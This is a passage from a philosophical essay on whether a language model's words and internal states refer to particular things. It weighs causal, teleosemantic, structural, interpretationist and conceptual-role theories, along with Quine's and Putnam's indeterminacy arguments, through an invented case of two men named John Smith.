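Representing predicate–argument structure takes more than recording each word's position. In "the author was saved by the lawyer", the author comes first but the lawyer does the saving. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's vector for "the lawyer saved the author" with its vectors for that passive sentence, which describes the same event, and for "the author saved the lawyer", which reverses the roles. In four older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, the similarity between vectors depended on grammatical form and not on who saved whom, although people's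 similarity ratings did reflect this. Some attention heads carried the information reliably, but it had little influence on the vector as a whole.

Information can be available in a model's vectors even if it has little influence on their overall similarity. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct sentences from a model's vector at the full stop. In seven models it recovered every simple subject–verb–object sentence. But when sentence structure varied, grammatical roles fitted the vectors less well than roles based on word position, such as "second word from the start", which are not arguments of a predicate.

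GPT-OSS did use grammatical structure when a task needed it. McCoy and colleagues could move an adjective from the object to the subject, so that the model treated "the economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists were polite. This worked 98% of the time, and moving whole relative clauses worked 96%. In a separate test, edits that followed word order but ignored grammar mostly failed. There is evidence for this mark, but it depends on the task, and many models still fail when two relations have to share one word.

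McCoy and colleagues conclude that models are approximately symbolic, and one of their decoder results supports this. On complex sentences, the decoder for GPT-OSS's middle layer was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% with cleaner versions produced by the formula, even though it was trained only on the model's own. The decoder seems to have learned a symbolic structure that the model implements imperfectly. Human thought may be imperfect in similar ways, since Lupyan (2023) argues in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that discrete constituents and role-filler independence fit human cognition poorly too. Models therefore have something like a language of thought to a degree, at least on structured tasks.

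### Variables that point to other symbols

A variable in a computer program is a clear case of a symbol that stands for something else. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs with lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j". The model has to give the value of the variable in the last line. Finding that value can take up to four steps, and the programs include other chains of variables as distractors.

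At first the model guessed numbers and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to favour numbers from the first two lines, which raised accuracy to 56%. Finally it learned to follow the chain and exceeded 99.9%. Attention heads in successive layers pass the value from line to line. Separate parts of the residual stream represent numbers and variable names. Swapping only the number part changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time.

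Programmers call this process dereferencing, but it isn't reference in the philosophical sense, because the chain from w ends at the token "2", which is another symbol. The same is true of Li and Webb's networks, which bind and retrieve tokens with names like "tok13" that aren't about anything.

The same inner syntax is generally compatible with different interpretations. Suppose a system stores R(a, b) and R(b, c), and has a rule for deriving R(a, c). The derivation could be sound reasoning about people, if R means "is taller than" and the letters stand for Alice, Bob and Carol, or equally sound reasoning about cities, if R means "is north of" and the letters stand for Seattle, Portland and San Francisco. More stored sentences would rule out some interpretations, but the permutation argument suggests that they could never leave only one.

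A formal semantics doesn't remove this problem. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, interpret each vector as referring to an object, each position in the vector as a property, and the number at that position as the object's value for that property. They interpret a weight matrix as a rule for how those properties are kept, replaced or combined. The same mathematics would work if the vector for Alice referred to Bob, and they say explicitly that they assume an interpretation and don't explain what makes it the right one.

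### The disjunction problem

Fodor accepted that syntax doesn't determine reference and tried to explain reference by what causes a symbol to occur. The simplest causal theory is that a symbol means whatever reliably causes it, but this theory faces the disjunction problem. Let G be a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and suppose G also activates on texts about the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, another red suspension bridge. If G means whatever activates it, then it means "the Golden Gate Bridge or the 25 de Abril Bridge". G's activation on a text about the Lisbon bridge would then be correct, and by the same reasoning no activation could be a mistake.

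Fodor's solution, which he set out most fully in *A Theory of Content* (1990), is asymmetric dependence. A symbol means X if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
2. Xs have actually caused some of its occurrences.
3. If anything else causes the symbol, it does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.

The third condition matters most in deciding what G means. Suppose the Lisbon bridge activates G only because it resembles the Golden Gate. If the Golden Gate didn't activate G, the Lisbon bridge wouldn't either. But if the model learned to tell the two apart, the Golden Gate would still activate G. The Lisbon bridge's link to G therefore depends on the Golden Gate's link, but not the reverse, so G means the Golden Gate Bridge. Under the theory, G would still mean the Golden Gate if a text about Lisbon activated it because the model associates the two bridges.

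### Which dependence is basic?

In principle, a researcher could disable each link in turn and see whether the other survives:

| What G means | Golden Gate link disabled | Lisbon link disabled |
|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | Lisbon texts stop activating G | Golden Gate texts still activate G |
| The Lisbon bridge | Lisbon texts still activate G | Golden Gate texts stop activating G |
| Either bridge | Lisbon texts still activate G | Golden Gate texts still activate G |

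But a link in Fodor's sense is a law, and a researcher can interrupt it at many places in a network. If they disable the components that recognise the words "Golden Gate", texts about Lisbon will probably still activate G, because they use other words. That would suggest that G means either bridge. If they disable a later component that responds to red suspension bridges in general, both links may fail, and G might seem to mean any bridge of that type. Interventions can show how the links run through the network, but someone still has to decide which interruption counts as breaking the law.

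One could also retrain the model without any texts about the Golden Gate. If no feature like G developed, this would suggest that the Lisbon link depended on the Golden Gate link. But that experiment tests how the links arose, while Fodor meant the dependence to hold between them as they are now, and the two can differ. For example, the model that Wu and colleagues trained learned the shortcut of using the first line before it learned the general method. The shortcut stayed active after training, but the general method overrode it whenever the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

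Activation strength and steering don't settle the matter either. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the Golden Gate feature isn't just a feature for bridges, because it activates most strongly on the Golden Gate Bridge. But stronger activation doesn't establish the dependence that Fodor's theory requires, since a caricature might activate a feature for a face more strongly than the face does. Steering shows what the model does once the feature is active, whereas Fodor's theory is about what activates it.

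### Objections to asymmetric dependence

The most important objection for language models is that texts are a nearer cause of G than the bridge is. The bridge affects a text-only model through texts, so if those texts didn't activate G, the bridge wouldn't either. But the texts could still activate G if the bridge had never existed and people had only written novels about it. The bridge's link to G therefore depends on the texts' link to G, and not the reverse, which seems to imply that G means a kind of text.

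Fodor answered the parallel problem about perception by saying that no particular set of appearances is essential. A horse can cause thoughts of horses by its look, sound or tracks, and losing any one of these would leave the others. This reply is fairly convincing for the Golden Gate feature, which responds to mentions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, but weaker for a feature that responds to only one spelling of a name.

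Critics also ask why the dependence should hold. The natural explanation is that the model applies G to the Lisbon bridge because it mistakes that bridge for the Golden Gate, but this explanation assumes that G already means the Golden Gate. Fodor said that he was giving a sufficient condition for meaning and didn't have to explain why anything meets it. That is a legitimate position, but it leaves researchers no independent way to decide which interruption to a network is relevant.

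Finally, the theory fits kinds of things better than individuals. There may be laws about how suspension bridges affect a model, but it is less clear that there are laws about one bridge in San Francisco. If someone built an exact replica elsewhere, texts describing it would activate G just as well, and neither link would seem more basic. Fodor can exclude the replica with the second condition, because only the original has actually caused any occurrences of G. But then the symbol's actual history picks out the bridge, rather than asymmetric dependence.

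## What could make an internal state refer to one particular thing?

Fodor's theory had to fall back on a symbol's actual history to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from a replica. Some theories of reference start from history, while others start from the structure of a system's states or from its behaviour.

Much of the debate about language models concerns the words they output rather than their internal states, but one can refer to a person when the other doesn't. Someone who reads out a sentence about Obama in a language they don't know has produced a name that refers to him, though they may not be thinking of him. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue is thinking of a person but has produced no word for them. A theory of how words refer helps to decide whether a model's statement is true, but an overseer needs a theory of how internal states refer to work out whom the model's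 plans concern.

### Two people called John Smith

To compare the theories, suppose there are two men named John Smith. One is an architect from Hull who designed a library in Bristol. The other is a surgeon from York who works in Leeds. A model's training text contains 700 sentences about the architect and 300 about the surgeon. In a later stage of training, people compare the model's answers and reward the more accurate ones. All their questions about a John Smith concern the surgeon.

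The model partly mixes up the two John Smiths. When it continues an article about the Bristol library, its internal state gives access to facts about the architect, but with the surgeon's birthplace, York, in place of his own. When a prompt contains only the name, a different state gives access to facts about both men, and the model writes "John Smith was born in York". That sentence is true if it refers to the surgeon and false if it refers to the architect.

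### Chains of use

In Saul Kripke's theory, a name starts to refer to a person when someone gives it to them, either in their presence or by describing them. Other people learn the name from earlier users, and it keeps referring to that person as long as they intend to use it for the same person as those users did. They don't need to know anything true about the person. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, so the aardvark's name doesn't refer to the emperor.

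Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to the words that models output. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though the description he has in mind fits Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would say nothing, because unlike Luke they don't belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model is trained on words with such histories, so its own words could refer even if it has no contact with the world. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, and whether it needs some minimal intention to use words as the community does.

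Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that picking up a name from others and using it to refer to the same thing requires no intention to do so. Someone who picks up a name must do something to ensure that they keep using it as others did, but forming an intention is only one way to do this. Training ensures it for a model by making the model use names as they are used in the training text.

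Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the argument for names and for terms like "water", but not for words like "democracy", "here" and "us". They also raise two objections that would apply to names. The first is that the tokens a model processes have no history of use. For example, GPT-4's tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and no community has handed down "lessness" as a word. The second is that people, rather than words, do the referring, and this takes intentions and an inner model of the world.

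Lederman and Mahowald (2024) answer the objection about tokens in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* by comparing language models with photocopiers. A photocopier responds only to ink, yet the word "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet. Whether a copy inherits reference depends on whether the process reliably passes on higher-level features of the original. They argue that even a model's new sentences can inherit meaning from its training text, because a model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. This doesn't answer the other objection, since Baggio and Murphy could say that the photocopy also depends on its readers.

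In the library article, the sentences that most influence the model's use of "John Smith" are presumably about the architect, so the name refers to him and the model's statement about his birthplace is wrong. It is harder to say whom the bare name refers to, because training makes the model use it as the texts did, and the texts used it for two people. A person who had heard of both would normally have one of them in mind, but Koch's substitute for an intention preserves both chains without selecting one. Evans's version, on which a name refers to its dominant causal source, would favour the architect. Applying either version would require knowing which training sentences led to this output and whom they were about.

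*Does ChatGPT refer?* denies that chains of communication reach a model's names. Its 2025 draft relies instead on the intentions of the designers, who built the model to give true sentences relevant to a query. Lederman and Mahowald object to views of this kind. They argue that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probability of sentences, and that it would be odd if only the chatbot's output had meaning. The designers have probably never heard of either Smith, so their intentions could pick one out only through the user's query, and a query that contains only the name doesn't distinguish the two.

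### Do words need a speaker's intentions?

*Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp, 2025) starts from Keith Donnellan's and Kripke's criticisms, in the 1960s and 1970s, of description theories. In the talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes two approaches to meaning. On a subjectivist account, a word gets its meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces it. On a consumerist account, it gets its meaning from the language, whatever its user believes or intends. Pepp thinks that human language has both kinds of meaning and that a model's output has only the consumerist kind, but that this doesn't make its meaning an illusion.

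A purely consumerist account has difficulty with shared names, because English has a separate name for each John Smith, the names look the same, and something has to determine which one the model has used. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that only a speaker's intentions can do this. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false. Her intention, rather than her listeners' interpretation, therefore fixed the meaning of "bat".

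They extend the argument to pronouns, to words like "tall", and then to all words. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain, and the speaker's intention determines which convention applies. They argue that models have no such intentions, so there is no fact about what the models' words mean. They accept that people can still gain knowledge from the output.

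This is persuasive for the bare name, because nothing in the model seems to select one Smith. It is less persuasive as a claim about all output. Sita's intention matters because her words came from a belief about one kind of bat and not the other. Models can also have different states for two things that share a name, as with the two Georgias. If a model outputs "John Smith" because its state for the surgeon is active, that state might select the surgeon even if the model has no full intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that a model trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to. Whether their denial succeeds therefore depends partly on what internal states can represent.

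### From words to vectors

Kripke's theory doesn't apply directly to internal states, because a chain of use needs something that people can pass on. The architect's parents gave him a name, and reporters repeated it. But training creates a new vector in each model, so the vector has no earlier uses from which it could inherit a reference.

A weaker argument does carry over to the vector, which depends causally on texts about the architect and, through them, on him. But the vector also depends on the reporters who wrote the texts and on the spelling of his name. For the word, the original act of naming singles out the architect from everything else in its history. The vector has no equivalent, though perhaps it could borrow its reference from the name it helps the model to process. That won't work if the model has two vectors for the same name, or if a text mentions only "the designer of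 the library", because there is then no name to borrow from.

So a vector's causal history supplies candidates for what it refers to, but something else has to determine which one it is. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, also argues that theories based on causal chains don't explain how a model selects among the many things it associates with an expression. Rhee proposes that a name has a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, inferences and uses, which a model spreads across many numbers and recovers according to context. This could explain how a model keeps Paris in France apart from Paris in Texas, but not whom a profile is about if it mixes two people.

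A word and the internal state that produces it could refer to different things. Suppose that, while continuing the library article, the model produces "York" by briefly activating a state for the surgeon. The sentence would still be about the architect, even though the state referred to the surgeon.

### What training selected a state to do

Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by its function, and its function by its history. The heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals to survive by pumping it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this to language models. They argue first about internal states, and hold that outputs get their meaning from the states that cause them. A state must meet two conditions to refer to something:

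1. It carries information about that thing, through a causal link that may be indirect. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, and a model's training text gives it a similar link.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information, and the system uses it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that training can meet the second condition. The first is that after a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences between pairs of answers. If people prefer the more accurate answer, this training strengthens states that carry information about the world, because those states help to produce true answers. The second, more tentative argument is that a situation can be described in many ways, so representing the situation is often more efficient than memorising the descriptions. For example,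 the small model trained on Othello moves developed states that track the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains.

The theory explains errors well, since a state can have the function of carrying information about the architect and still give the wrong birthplace. It also implies that we couldn't settle what a model's states refer to just by examining the finished model. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that if an untrained model had, by chance, exactly the same weights as a trained one, its states would refer to nothing, even though the two models would behave identically.

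Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that training on preferences is too marginal to give a model's states content, because it isn't what makes models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how capable a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions. This is a good reply, but reference to particular people is a harder problem, because raters can ask about only a small share of the people in the training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière also limit the argument from preferences to domains where raters emphasised accuracy, and the argument from prediction to domains that resemble games, so most people called John Smith may fall outside both.

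In the invented case, most of the text was about the architect, but the raters rewarded accurate answers only about the surgeon. Their questions therefore plausibly gave the bare-name state the function of carrying information about the surgeon. Rewarding accuracy in general doesn't explain which Smith a particular state is about, because even if it gives every such state the function of carrying information about whoever the text concerns, that function is the same for both Smiths.

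Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside philosophers' worries about whether content is determinate, because they think theories of content should be judged as scientific explanations. They later suggested, in a post on the Brains Blog, that a model's states may have partly alien contents that don't match human concepts. The bare-name state could be an example, if it tracks a combination of two men that was useful for predicting text.

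### Matching the structure of the world

On a map, the distances between dots match the distances between cities. This is a structural correspondence, a pairing of two sets of items in which the relations within one set match the relations within the other. Language models have many such correspondences with the world. Abdou and colleagues found that models' internal states for similar colours were closer together than those for dissimilar colours.

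Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a correspondence between a model's states and the world can make those states represent the world only if the system exploits it. Later processing has to be sensitive to the relations between the states, and the system's success has to depend on how well those relations match the world. A correspondence alone is not enough because correspondences are too easy to find, a point that goes back at least to Max Newman in 1928. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that two models can have similar geometries while responding to different properties of their input.

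Merullo and colleagues found some evidence of the required sensitivity. Adding the same vector at certain layers changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and from "China" to "Beijing". However, the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world rather than with patterns in text. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but people keep writing "Warsaw". The answer "Warsaw" is then a failure if the model's task is to identify the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict text. Williams uses training to decide which task the model has. Training to predict text rewards probable continuations, while training on human feedback can reward true answers.

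Williams proposes an experiment to tell whether a model exploits a correspondence between its states and the structure of the world or one between its states and the structure of text. The two structures differ because, for example, writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. A researcher could adjust the model's states to match one structure more closely, then the other, and compare how each change affects the model's success. Chen and colleagues did part of this experiment. They found that moving a model's state for a city away from the city's correct location made the model much worse at naming the city's country, but they didn't test the correspondence with text.

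To adapt the experiment to John Smith, one could move the bare-name state closer to the architect's relations to places and colleagues, then closer to the surgeon's. If the second change improved the model's answers more, that would be evidence that the state refers to the surgeon. But the result depends on which answers count as correct, and the raters asked only about the surgeon, so it would depend heavily on the training history. Structure alone, like inner syntax, also can't single out an individual. Structural correspondence therefore explains how models represent colours or geography more convincingly than how they represent one person.

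### The best explanation of behaviour

When a model invents a name, Lederman and Mahowald's comparison of language models with photocopiers faces what they call the novel reference problem. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for them and give facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but the training text presumably never used it for him, so the model couldn't have copied its reference.

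People's intentions might still supply the reference, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways this could happen, each with its own difficulty:

- **Training on human feedback.** Models without it could probably do the task too.
- **The model's creators.** Different creators could build the same model for different purposes.
- **The author of the prompt.** A random process could have generated the same prompt.
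- **The reader.** A reader could interpret a sentence that the wind blew into the sand equally well, though it would have no meaning. Lederman and Mahowald still consider this the most promising of the four, and mention Cappelen and Dever as defenders.

They themselves suggest that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They support this with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them, and assuming that the system is rational, explains its behaviour well. The explanation must also predict what the system would do in other situations, such as how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. They claim that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should count examples like this as evidence that models have intentions, but they don't claim that interpretationism is true.

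A simpler explanation may be that the model introduced the name by giving a description. Koch allows that a model could do this, in which case "Marion Starlight" would refer to whoever fits the description. It might also be possible to test whether the new name gets its referent from an existing representation. It would seem to if transplanting the model's state for "Robespierre" into the position of "Marion Starlight" left its later answers unchanged, while transplanting its state for Danton changed them. Lederman and Mahowald accept that their examples are also evidence for internal representations in this more general sense.

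An interpretationist would study the John Smith case by asking the model more questions. If asked while writing about the library, the model would presumably list the architect's other buildings and not mention surgery, so the best explanation is that it is writing about the architect. Given only the name, it might attribute both careers to one man, and the best explanation would then be that it believes in a single John Smith who designs libraries and performs operations. That interpretation predicts the model's answers well but doesn't determine which of the real men the model is wrong about.

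### Meaning without reference

Perhaps the bare-name state has a meaning without having a referent. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that an internal state gets its meaning mainly from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other internal states. They point out that people understand "postage stamp" well enough to imagine stamps made of glass or larger than a house. Something is a stamp because of its connection to payment, letters and delivery. A model that has learned these connections has learned an important part of the meaning. In their view, reference is part of the role of some concepts but not others.

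On this view, the bare-name state's role combines the architect's connections with the surgeon's. A researcher would describe the state's meaning by measuring how it relates to the model's states for Bristol, Leeds, libraries and hospitals. That description would be complete even if neither man fitted it.

Conceptual role theory explains general concepts like "stamp" better than it explains names. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that having the right relationships to other concepts can determine what a concept refers to, but Luke's only substantive connection to "Peano" picks out Gödel instead. If the concepts of two people had exactly the same connections, conceptual role couldn't distinguish between them, even though a promise to pay one person is not a promise to pay the other. Conceptual role can explain what a model would infer about John Smith, but not how those inferences could be wrong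 about a particular man.

### Where the theories agree

The table compares what each view implies about the two examples and what one would have to measure.

| View | Mainly about | Library article | Bare name | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of use (Koch) | Output words | Architect | No clear choice | Which training sentences led to the name |
| Public language (Pepp) | Output words | Architect, given the context | No clear choice | How people use the name, and what the context adds |
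| Denial (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Output words | Nobody | Nobody | Whether the model has intentions |
| Function from training (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Internal states | Architect, if predicting text is enough | Probably the surgeon | Training records, and how the network uses the state |
| Exploited structure (Williams) | Internal states | Probably the architect | Depends on the experiment | Effects of changing relations between states |
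| Interpretationism (Lederman and Mahowald) | Attitudes and output words | Architect | One imagined man with both careers | Answers to further questions |
| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | Internal states | A role that mostly fits the architect | A role that mixes the two | Relations between states |

In the library article, every view except the denial that internal states refer to anything supports the conclusion that the state refers to the architect, because the source of the information, its use in the network and the model's behaviour are all evidence for it. The case of Obama is similar, so researchers can reasonably describe a state as being about Obama without first choosing a theory.

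For the bare name, the source and the training history point to different men, and the behaviour points to neither. Cappelen and Dever think that more than one mechanism can determine reference, so a word and an internal state could get their referents in different ways. For a word, the chain of use is the most plausible mechanism, because it explains how Luke can make a false claim about Peano. For an internal state, it seems best to use its causal history to find the candidates and its function in the network to choose between them. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose something similar, but they would need to show that training can give a state a function that concerns one person.

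A small model could help test this. Researchers could write all the text about two invented John Smiths, varying the number of sentences about each man independently of how often they reward accurate answers about him. They could then see whether the bare-name state, and the answers it leads to, depend on the amount of text or on the rewards. If the rewards didn't affect the state, it would be hard to argue that they gave it the function of carrying information about one Smith.

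## Is there always a fact about which thing is meant?

The theories of reference differ on which John Smith the bare-name state refers to. It may refer to one of the two men, though nobody has worked out which. Or there may be no answer, because nothing about the model, its training or the world favours one man over the other. Reference is determinate when the facts single out one referent. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that reference is never determinate. If Quine was right, the problem also affects a model's state for Obama.

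### Rabbits and the rest of the universe

In 1960, Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist translates the word as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and "gavagai" could refer to any of these. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference.

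Quine's later argument is more general. It uses a proxy function, a rule that pairs each thing with its own stand-in. For example, the stand-in for a cat named Tabitha could be the whole universe except Tabitha. Suppose "Tabitha" refers to that stand-in, and "is asleep" applies to the stand-ins of sleeping things. Then "Tabitha is asleep" is true in exactly the same cases as before. Quine thought the only evidence about what people's words refer to is when they accept a sentence and what they infer from it. If the new interpretation fits that evidence equally well, nothing favours the view that "Tabitha" refers to the cat over the view that it refers to the rest of the universe.

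Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, objects that the reinterpretation doesn't fit equally well. Suppose London's stand-in is Mount Everest, Everest's is the moon and the moon's is London. "London is foggy" then amounts to "Everest is the stand-in of a foggy place". Someone who came to believe that Everest didn't exist would reject the second sentence but could still accept the first. The second also supports inferences that the first doesn't, such as that London has a stand-in. Using numbers as stand-ins wouldn't avoid the problem if, as Quine held, experience could in principle overturn any belief, even one about numbers.

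This is a good objection to Quine, whose argument depends on the evidence supporting rival interpretations equally. It does not settle whether the truth of sentences could determine what their words refer to.

### Moving every name one place

Hilary Putnam argued that it couldn't. The simplest version of the argument, as PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* explains, only rearranges the objects that words refer to. Suppose there are three people. Ada taught Ben, Ben taught Cleo, and there was no other teaching. Now move every name one place round, so that "Ada" refers to Ben, "Ben" to Cleo and "Cleo" to Ada. Call this shift f, so f(Ada) = Ben, and let f⁻¹ be the shift that undoes it. To compensate, "taught" must now stand for a different relation, taught*:

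x taught* y if and only if f⁻¹(x) taught f⁻¹(y)

Since Ada taught Ben, Ben taught* Cleo. Since Ben taught Cleo, Cleo taught* Ada. Every sentence keeps its truth value:

| Sentence | What it means after the shift | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada taught Ben | Ben taught* Cleo | True | True |
| Ben taught Cleo | Cleo taught* Ada | True | True |
| Ada taught Cleo | Ben taught* Ada | False | False |
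| Nobody taught Ada | Nobody taught* Ben | True | True |

This works in general because f(a) taught* f(b) exactly when a taught b. Words like "nobody" still cover the same three people, and "and" and "not" depend only on the truth of the sentences they apply to. Any other rearrangement would also work. There are six ways to assign three names to three people, and 3,628,800 ways to assign ten names to ten.

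The same problem arises for experiments on a model. Suppose researchers patch the state for Ada into the question "Whom did X teach?", the model answers "Ben", and they conclude that the state refers to Ada. On the shifted interpretation, the state refers to Ben and the answer refers to Cleo, whom Ben taught*, so the answer is still correct. Asking the model more questions about teaching wouldn't show which interpretation is right.

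Asking what would have been true in other circumstances would not help either. Putnam defined "cat*" and "mat*" so that "a cat is on a mat" and "a cat* is on a mat*" have the same truth value in every possible situation, even though actual cats* are cherries and actual mats* are trees.

Putnam was arguing against metaphysical realism, the view that the world is independent of our theories and that even a theory that passes every possible test could be false. Putnam did not believe that "cat" might refer to cherries. *Realism and Reason* (Putnam, 1977) uses a theorem of logic to argue that a consistent theory that passes every such test always has an interpretation on which it is true, as long as the world contains the right number of things. A realist who says this is the wrong interpretation has to explain what makes another one right.

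### How little structure alone determines

*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) points out that the mathematician Max Newman had anticipated the argument in 1928. Newman was responding to Bertrand Russell's suggestion that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how things are related but not what the things or relations are. Newman objected that we would then know little more than how many things there are.

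In logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation. So the claim that some relation links three things in a chain, the first to the second and the second to the third, is true of any three things. It is true of Ada, Ben and Cleo, and also of a spoon, a lake and a planet, because we can list the spoon with the lake and the lake with the planet. The claim is false only if fewer than three things exist.

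The objection is much weaker once we say which relation we mean. If "taught" keeps its ordinary meaning, only one of the six ways of assigning the three names gives the right truth values. Similarly, a researcher could easily be wrong to claim that the distances between a model's states for cities match the distances between the cities in kilometres. Two individuals would still be interchangeable if they had all the same relations, and this kind of symmetry also matters when researchers match states across models. Apart from such cases, the remaining problem is to explain what makes "taught" mean taught rather than taught*.

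### Causes, and words about causes

An obvious reply to Putnam is that causes connect the name "Ada" to Ada and not to Ben. Putnam answered that how the word "causes" gets its referent is just as puzzling. If we reinterpret "causes" along with everything else, "Ada causes people to use the name 'Ada'" stays true when the name refers to Ben. On this view, a causal theory of reference is just more theory, which we can reinterpret like the rest.

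Lewis replies that this confuses a constraint with a description of it. A causal theory requires a name to stand in the causal relation to its referent, not just that the sentence about causes be true. "Ada" doesn't stand in that relation to Ben, whatever anyone means by "causes". Lewis adds that the rules of debate favour the sceptic, who can always ask what the words of the latest answer refer to, so the other side may be right even though it can't win the exchange.

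Lewis's reply is convincing, and it applies easily to networks. Suppose researchers delete every text about Ada, retrain the model and find that it develops no state for Ada. Reinterpreting the words in their paper wouldn't change which texts they deleted.

Putnam also objected that many factors contribute to any event, and that people pick out one of them as the cause based on their interests, not on anything in nature. Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, admits he has no theory of causation that answers this. But the objection would apply equally to causal explanations in psychology, economics and history, so accepting it would cast doubt on those too.

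Devitt thinks the causal reply needs a further step. The word "cat" has causal connections to dogs as well as cats, so someone could define a rival relation, reference*, that links "cat" to dogs and has a causal theory of its own. For Devitt, reference is special because of its role in explaining thoughts and actions. A woman sees a cat named Nana, thinks "I love that cat" and strokes her. If we take her thought to be about dogs, it no longer explains why she stroked Nana.

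The same reasoning applies to a model that acts. If a model handling a company's email forms a plan to warn Ada and the warning reaches her inbox, we can explain this by saying that the plan was about her. The shifted interpretation, under which the plan was about Ben, doesn't explain why Ada got the message. This reasoning helps less with a model that only produces text, because what its words refer to is also in dispute.

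Causal history still leaves more than one candidate for what a name refers to. Whoever named the cat Nana was in contact with the whole cat but also with one stage of its life, so why does the name refer to the whole cat? Devitt calls this the qua-problem and doubts that causal history alone can solve it.

### Our own language and someone else's

Another response is that the puzzle arises only if we treat our own language as foreign. Van Fraassen (1997) argues in *Putnam's Paradox* that if we can use the word "cat", we can reject any interpretation on which it doesn't refer to cats. Anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language can't do this, and van Fraassen accepts that they may never find a unique translation.

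Van Fraassen's solution applies to a model's English output, which is in our language, but not to its vectors, because nobody speaks a language made of them. Interpretability researchers are still in a better position than the anthropologists, because they can change a vector and see what happens, and they can sometimes trace the texts it came from.

### Natural properties

In Lewis's own solution, some classes are more eligible than others to be what a word refers to. Classes whose members really resemble each other, such as the class of silver things, are more eligible than arbitrary collections. Lewis thinks the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between eligible referents and true beliefs. A class is more eligible the more directly one can define it from the fundamental properties of physics. The class of cats needs a long definition, but an arbitrary class needs a far longer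 one.

The definition of taught* uses both teaching and a rule for shifting people round, so "taught" is more likely to mean taught than taught*. Once the meaning of "taught" is fixed, the facts about who taught whom determine which person each name refers to. The eligibility of the people themselves would not determine this, because Ada is no more natural a referent than Ben. Lewis also concedes that rabbit stages are hardly less eligible than rabbits. Van Fraassen rejects natural classes as metaphysics that we need only if we forget that we already understand our own language.

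For networks, eligibility seems useful as a starting assumption but not as a final test. It is a reason to label a feature "the Golden Gate Bridge" rather than "the Golden Gate Bridge until 2030 and a Lisbon bridge afterwards". But training could produce a state that tracks an untidy class because doing so helps to predict text. If interventions show that a state tracks such a class, a label for that class is better than a tidier one. Lewis's view permits this, since it allows less eligible referents when there is a good reason.

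### Ignorance or no referent

An internal state of a model has no single referent if even someone who knew the correct theory of reference, every weight in the model, the source of every training text and the result of every possible intervention couldn't name one. If that person could name one, we are merely ignorant of it.

Putnam's argument shows that the truth values of sentences don't determine what their words refer to, and Newman's shows that structure alone doesn't either. To conclude that nothing has a determinate referent, we would also have to assume that nothing else constrains reference. Causal history and the explanation of action are good candidates for further constraints, so the arguments don't show that a network's state for Obama might equally well refer to a cherry.

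Lewis distinguishes this radical indeterminacy from a moderate kind, in which a few similar candidates remain. He thinks the moderate kind undeniably exists. Networks seem likely to have it in at least three situations.

### The thing or the texts about it

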